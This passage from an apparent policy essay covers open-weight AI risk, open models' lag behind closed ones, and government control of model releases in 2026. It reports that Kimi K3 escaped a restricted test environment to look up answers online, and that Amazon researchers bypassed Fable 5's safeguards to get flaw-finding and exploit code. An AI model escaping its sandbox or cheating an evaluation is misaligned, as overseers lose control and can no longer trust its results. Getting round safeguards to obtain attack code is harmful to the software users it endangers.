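Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals break into 1,000 companies a year using existing tools. If a developer sells access to a new model with filters, the number rises to 1,050. If it publishes the weights instead, the number would rise to 1,200, but defenders also use the model and prevent 80 of those break-ins, leaving 1,120. The marginal risk of publishing is then 120 break-ins a year compared with no release, and 70 compared with paid access. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the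 marginal risk is close to zero.

That last result raises the same problem as the replacement argument about military work, because each of several developers could truthfully say that its own model added almost no risk. Marginal risk is a good measure of one developer's decision, but it doesn't capture the combined effect of all their decisions well.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much risk open models add beyond existing technology for two threats. People can retrain open image models to make sexual pictures of a particular person without consent, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues considered this added risk substantial and hard to defend against. They considered the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had other tools and they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this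 purpose.

The second conclusion was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Automatic updates give defenders much of their advantage in ordinary software, but they don't help if the attack arrives before the update. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also found criminals using cheap open models.

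The low estimate also depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. A restricted release like that of Mythos is one way to give defenders that advantage. Someone who cites Kapoor and colleagues in favour of open weights therefore has some reason to accept a period when only defenders have the strongest models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

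How long that period can last depends on how soon somebody publishes an equal model. To measure the delay, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's overall score on a set of tests and counts the days since a company first offered the public a closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared.

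Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. It became the highest-scoring American open model, but it was about three months behind Kimi. The Rundown AI reported that on Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%.

Other methods produce longer estimates of the delay. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

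| Comparison | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Ergo on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Best open models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Results for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, depended heavily on the test. In July, Fortune (2026) described K3 as a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule. The Decoder reported that it scored close to the leading closed models on popular tests, but far behind them on an independent British test of hacking ability.

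All these figures compare open models with closed models sold to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they have not released, so the figures overstate how much open weights narrow the gap between those companies and everyone else.

A three-month gap also affects Bostrom's argument about pausing. If a company paused for six months to work on controls, and open models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up about halfway through. But closed rivals would probably catch up sooner, so keeping weights private would not by itself let a company pause without losing its lead. Open developers might also slow down if the leader did. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and several other Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers. If the accusation is true, wide paid access to closed models helps open ones catch up.

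### Removing dangerous skills before publication

An open developer has to deal with dangerous abilities before it publishes a model. In August, after Moonshot had published K3's weights, the model escaped from a restricted test environment to look up the answers online. Moonshot could only publish a better successor and hope that people switched, whereas a company that ran the only copy could have withdrawn it.

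Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
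| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot said it did not want to extend what freely available models could do, which amounts to a limit on marginal risk. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's, which it would have beaten without the cuts. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Most of its ability to solve them must have survived the cuts, probably because it depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

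Someone who downloads the model may also be able to restore what the developer took out. Filters are the easiest protection to remove. Seger and colleagues note that deleting one line of code disables Stable Diffusion's filter. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, at least for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive retraining on such text, but it could still use the information when given it in a prompt. Hacking skill may be harder to keep out, because a model that writes good code already has most of it. An attacker would need to regain only 9.5 percentage points on Moonshot's test.

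Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models are not safe either. Fortune reported that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gained access to the model's hacking abilities. Kapoor and colleagues rightly argue that open models should be compared with closed models as they are, including their safeguard failures. Still, Anthropic could repair Fable's filters for every customer at once, which no developer can do for weights that people have downloaded.

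### Weights that any army can download

Meta's licence did not keep its open model Llama out of military research. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early version to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and intelligence work. Reuters based its report on research papers, which don't show that the army put the chatbot into service.

Meta argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The argument was convenient for Meta, but it is stronger now than in 2024 because Kimi, a Chinese model, leads Raschka's ranking of open models. An American company can't keep capable AI from the Chinese army by withholding weights weaker than Kimi's, though withholding stronger ones might still work.

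The objection also extends beyond China. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could use them for the two purposes the company had refused to support, and so could any other government. Citizens could use the same model to investigate their rulers, as open-weights supporters might argue, but they would still have less power than a government that wants to watch them and also has police, cameras and money to buy personal records.

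### Who can run the largest models

Few people own computers that can run the strongest open models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). In 2023, Seger and colleagues estimated that a suitable chip with 80 gigabytes of memory rented for about $2 an hour. Just holding K3 takes at least 20 of those chips, which would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. A household can't afford to run the model all the time, but a university can, and a criminal gang could rent the chips for a day for less than $1,000.

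Bostrom expected openness to make computing power more important, because developers with the same software would differ mainly in how much of that software they could run. Influence over AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. He thought some people might reasonably prefer this to control by whichever laboratory made the crucial discovery. This would be a much smaller gain than giving everyone an equal share. Kapoor and colleagues similarly doubt that open models will reduce concentration among companies that supply chips and computing.

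Open weights have advantages even for people who rent access to a model. Someone who uses K3 through one hosting company can move to another, perhaps in a different country, and keep the same model. No single host can do what Anthropic did in June and cut off every user. Costs should also fall as chips and algorithms improve. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 but $450,000 two years later.

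Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that open models weaker than the best closed ones leave the leading companies' power largely intact, but that equally strong open models would have no enforceable safeguards. They also doubt that governments would allow open models that strong. They want new public-interest institutions with enough money and computing power to work at the frontier. These institutions would train independent experts and share knowledge without always publishing weights.

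In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), Schneier proposes that the government fund models and computers for everyone to use, alongside those of private companies. This would help people who can't afford the hardware. But an agency that ran the public model might be able to read what people asked it, so anyone who fears government surveillance would still want a model that could run elsewhere.

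A model can be useful without being the best, so the dilemma is less severe than it looks. One that is a few months behind can do much ordinary work, which gives customers an alternative if a leading company raises its prices or cuts them off. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. A company with closed models could publish the weights of an old one once someone else had published a model at least as capable in every dangerous respect. This would add little risk and let researchers examine a model that many people had used. Elon Musk's xAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year.

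## Whether governments should get models first and control their release

A government that distrusts both secretive companies and open weights can ask to see each new model first and to decide when others may have it. The US government moved far in that direction in 2026. It began the year opposed to regulating AI developers, but in June it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off a model it had started selling to the public three days earlier.

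### Testing a model and using it

A government agency may want early access to a model to test it or to use it. Testers measure what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, then report their findings. An intelligence agency wants the model for its own work, which may include breaking into foreign networks, and will want to keep it for as long as it is useful.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites a US official who said that Mythos found flaws in classified systems during an authorised exercise. Staff were using the model to test their own networks. Senator Mark Warner had earlier said that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later said Warner had misunderstood the director, according to Defense One's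 *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

Even on the milder account, the exercise supports letting governments use such models early, so they can repair their systems before attackers have an equally good tool. In April, however, CISA, which protects civilian government networks, still didn't have Mythos. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given more than 40 other organisations access to the model but had only briefed CISA on it. A government that waits for a company to grant it access may learn about vulnerabilities in its own networks later than a bank does.

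Another reason for early testing is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. A company that isn't allowed to know a secret nerve agent method can't easily tell whether its model's answer comes close to it. Officials who have tested a model themselves are also less likely to panic at the next report about it.

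Most objections concern how governments would use the models. An agency with exclusive use of a hacking model could turn it on journalists or an opposition party, and secrecy would make this hard to discover. Governments also have trouble keeping such tools secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and within weeks the WannaCry attack had used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

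Spying can also conflict with defence. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a router that American hospitals and a Chinese ministry both use. If the NSA reports the flaw, the manufacturer can fix it and protect the hospitals, but the agency loses a way into the ministry. A civilian testing institute would not be tempted to keep the flaw secret, which is a good reason to keep testing separate from intelligence work. President Trump's executive order of 2 June instead made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

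### What governments got in 2026

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute test the model's safeguards. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Companies have allowed these tests voluntarily.

Trump's order tried to make such cooperation routine. He had dropped a draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Sacks and others considered the draft's 90-day review too strict and likely to help Chinese competitors.

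Under the version Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may let the government help choose those partners. The government therefore gets a head start over banks and power companies as well as the public. Thirty days is a short time for repairs. After 30 days, the illustrative Mythos flaw that took 87 days from discovery to widespread patching would still have been with reviewers or maintainers. But an agency can at least disconnect a vulnerable system while it waits for a patch.

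Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes the extensive government processes it creates, including classified tests run by the NSA. Companies seem to have taken this as a sign that they should cooperate. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access, whether or not any rule requires it.

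In early August the administration told the largest developers that it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, including Chinese ones. An executive who had been briefed on the policy told the New York Times that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. Washington can't make a Chinese developer submit a model, which would help explain the exemption for Chinese models, but not for American open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

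### The NSA and Mythos

Intelligence agencies got to use models as well as test them. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA had Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days earlier, Amodei had met the White House chief of staff and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss how the government might use the model.

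In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use in offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. By August officials were calling this use "experimental". The NSA was using Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

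So the Pentagon was telling judges that Anthropic endangered national security while one of its agencies relied on the company's strongest model. A limited exception for valuable work can make sense, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear that the supplier might sabotage its products. Anthropic's position was more consistent than it looks, because neither of its two limits covered hacking foreign governments. But it withheld Mythos from the public as too dangerous while helping a spy agency use it for attacks, so the restricted release wasn't purely defensive.

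### Allies

Britain did best among the allies at getting access to Mythos, which its intelligence officials said they had through the AI Security Institute. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that other governments were also trying to get the model. The organisations that Anthropic added in June were in more than 15 countries and included operators of critical infrastructure.

In April an ally needed only Anthropic's consent for access, but from 12 June it also needed the US government's. When the government lifted its restrictions at the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with it over when foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5. A power company in an allied country might have planned its repairs around a tool that it then lost on a Friday evening. The New York Times points out that threats to cut off foreigners could push European customers towards Chinese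 models, which would deprive the United States of the influence that early access is supposed to protect.

### The June order

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 19 June | The NSA tells some analysts that they will lose Mythos 5 |
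| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The standoff began with a warning from Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service and develops its own models. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, who was already involved with Mythos because large US banks planned to use it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

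The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Axios reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. The department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. Giving that technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it stopped serving Americans as well.

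Restricting access by nationality is a strange way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. The order makes more sense given that the Commerce Department could already restrict exports, while Congress had not given anyone the power to suspend a dangerous model. The order also hurt the government, since parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, though they may have kept earlier versions.

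#### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It called the technique narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

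If that is right, Fable 5 added almost no risk, and the government removed it from sale over something people could do with other models. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product. The government has published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of something worse. The Cairo Review considers whether the government had secret intelligence that Chinese actors had gained access to Mythos, but says this was probably not the main reason for the removal.

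The government's best defence is that it had to decide quickly. An effective bypass can spread online within hours, and a suspension can be lifted, whereas the theft of a database can't be undone. That might justify withholding public reasons for a few days, but not for 19 days or after the danger had passed.

#### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless programming requests. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Anthropic also made four commitments:

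- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers helping the testers
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given the two sides a common way to judge severity when they argued in June.

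Nobody has published a document showing which of these promises the government required. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump's order of 2 June had included a disclaimer that it created no requirement for licences or approval before release. The approval is legally compatible with that disclaimer, which covers only one section of the order, because export controls come from other laws. In practice, a company could release a model without approval and then need approval to keep selling it.

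#### The critics

Some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, couldn't tell whether hostility to the company or extreme caution motivated the order, but called it "cartoonish" either way. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the government's worry evidently extended beyond Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. He argued, Kahn reports, that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

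The lack of procedure is the more serious complaint. Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, said that things felt "very ad hoc". Amazon could call a cabinet secretary, but a small company that found a worse flaw might not be able to. Amazon also competes with Anthropic. There is no sign that it acted in bad faith, but acting on private warnings without publishing evidence encourages companies to report their rivals.

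### Who should be able to stop a model

Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how this government had done it. Others would give officials either less power or much more.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wants a technically capable agency that works closely with companies on what they build and how they test it. She proposes assessing the strongest models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, rather than relying mainly on a test before public release, when companies will press for it to be rushed. If a company finished a model in January and began selling it in June, quarterly assessments would cover the model by spring, whereas a release test would come after five months of internal use.

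Companies could abuse this arrangement by winning over an agency that depends on them for information and whose staff may hope to work for them later. Toner proposes adding outside audits and legal liability, so that a court could still hold a company responsible if its regulator had been too lenient. However, an agency that can only inspect models may find a dangerous one and be unable to stop the company from using it.

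#### Power to block

In June, before the clash over Fable, Amodei called for mandatory tests and for government power to block or reverse a release when outside assessors found unacceptable risks. In November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that officials be able to block risky training and that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company normally took six months to build each model, the wait would slow it by at most a quarter to a third, and by less if older models could do some of the work. Amodei opposes a general pause.

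Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that society was lucky that Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, because no regulator could have forced it to. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but does not specify by how much, and the laws in California and New York don't let officials stop a release. The article proposes letting a regulator test a model and pause its release if the danger crosses a defined line. It argues that a pause wouldn't interfere with research, because the regulator would step in only when the company wanted to release the model widely. The power over training that Amodei proposes would also cover models that a company never intends to sell, which is an advantage now that the strongest ones stay private.

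A president could use either power to block a company he dislikes and spare one that supports him. The events of February and June make this a realistic fear. A law could require published thresholds, written reasons and a quick appeal, with an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss. Courts alone would be a weak check. Anthropic waited more than five months for Judge Lin's final ruling, and the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the government on national security. A model can lose its lead in weeks, so it could lose most of its value before the company won its case.

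#### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the centre has the staff and money to do it. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Certified outside assessors would also periodically examine powerful internal models.

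This gives a vindictive official little means of punishing a company, but it also lets a reckless company release a model after a bad report. The checks on that company would be publicity, liability and the loss of government customers, because OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models. Congress could also quietly defeat the scheme by underfunding CAISI until the deadlines passed. States could not easily fill the gap, because OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

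#### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% from one that earns $50 million. The large company may therefore welcome the rule because it removes competitors.

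Lawmakers can reduce this danger by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as New York does with its revenue threshold of $500 million. Amodei's waiting period would also place the heaviest burden on the companies with the strongest models, including his own. Insiders can influence a light-touch policy too. When Trump dropped the May draft, people with access to him got their way without a hearing or a vote. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Lawfare's Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called their analysis of the draft "AI Governance by Phone Call". Without rules, companies can abuse their freedom, and officials can still intervene when they choose, as they did three weeks later.

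#### Nationalisation

CIA director John Ratcliffe has said it would not be misplaced to compare AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". On that view, it is odd to leave them in private hands. The Cairo Review describes nationalisation as the last in a series of steps. A government first demands information, then requires its permission for some releases, then brings companies into classified work and claims priority over their computing power. It might take ownership only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The Cairo Review says the United States is still far from formal nationalisation, and predicts that companies will remain private but operate increasingly like defence contractors.

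Public ownership would remove shareholders' pressure to release models quickly. But it would put the army, the intelligence agencies and the strongest AI under one president, and leave no company that could refuse to supply the government. Congress could demand reports and control the budget, and courts could hear complaints, but both would struggle to oversee mostly secret work. A rival laboratory outside the government would be a better check, because its researchers could tell when officials were misrepresenting what a model can do.

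A government that controls the release of AI models would have a conflict of interest if it also owned shares in a developer. It would profit when that developer released a model early and when regulators delayed a competitor's. Trump suggested in June that the US government might take stakes in leading AI laboratories, as it already has in the chip maker Intel.

Even China, which has far more power over its companies, has mostly avoided taking them over. The Cairo Review argues this is because Beijing can already steer them through licences, data rules and access to computing power, and because a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the laboratories worth controlling.
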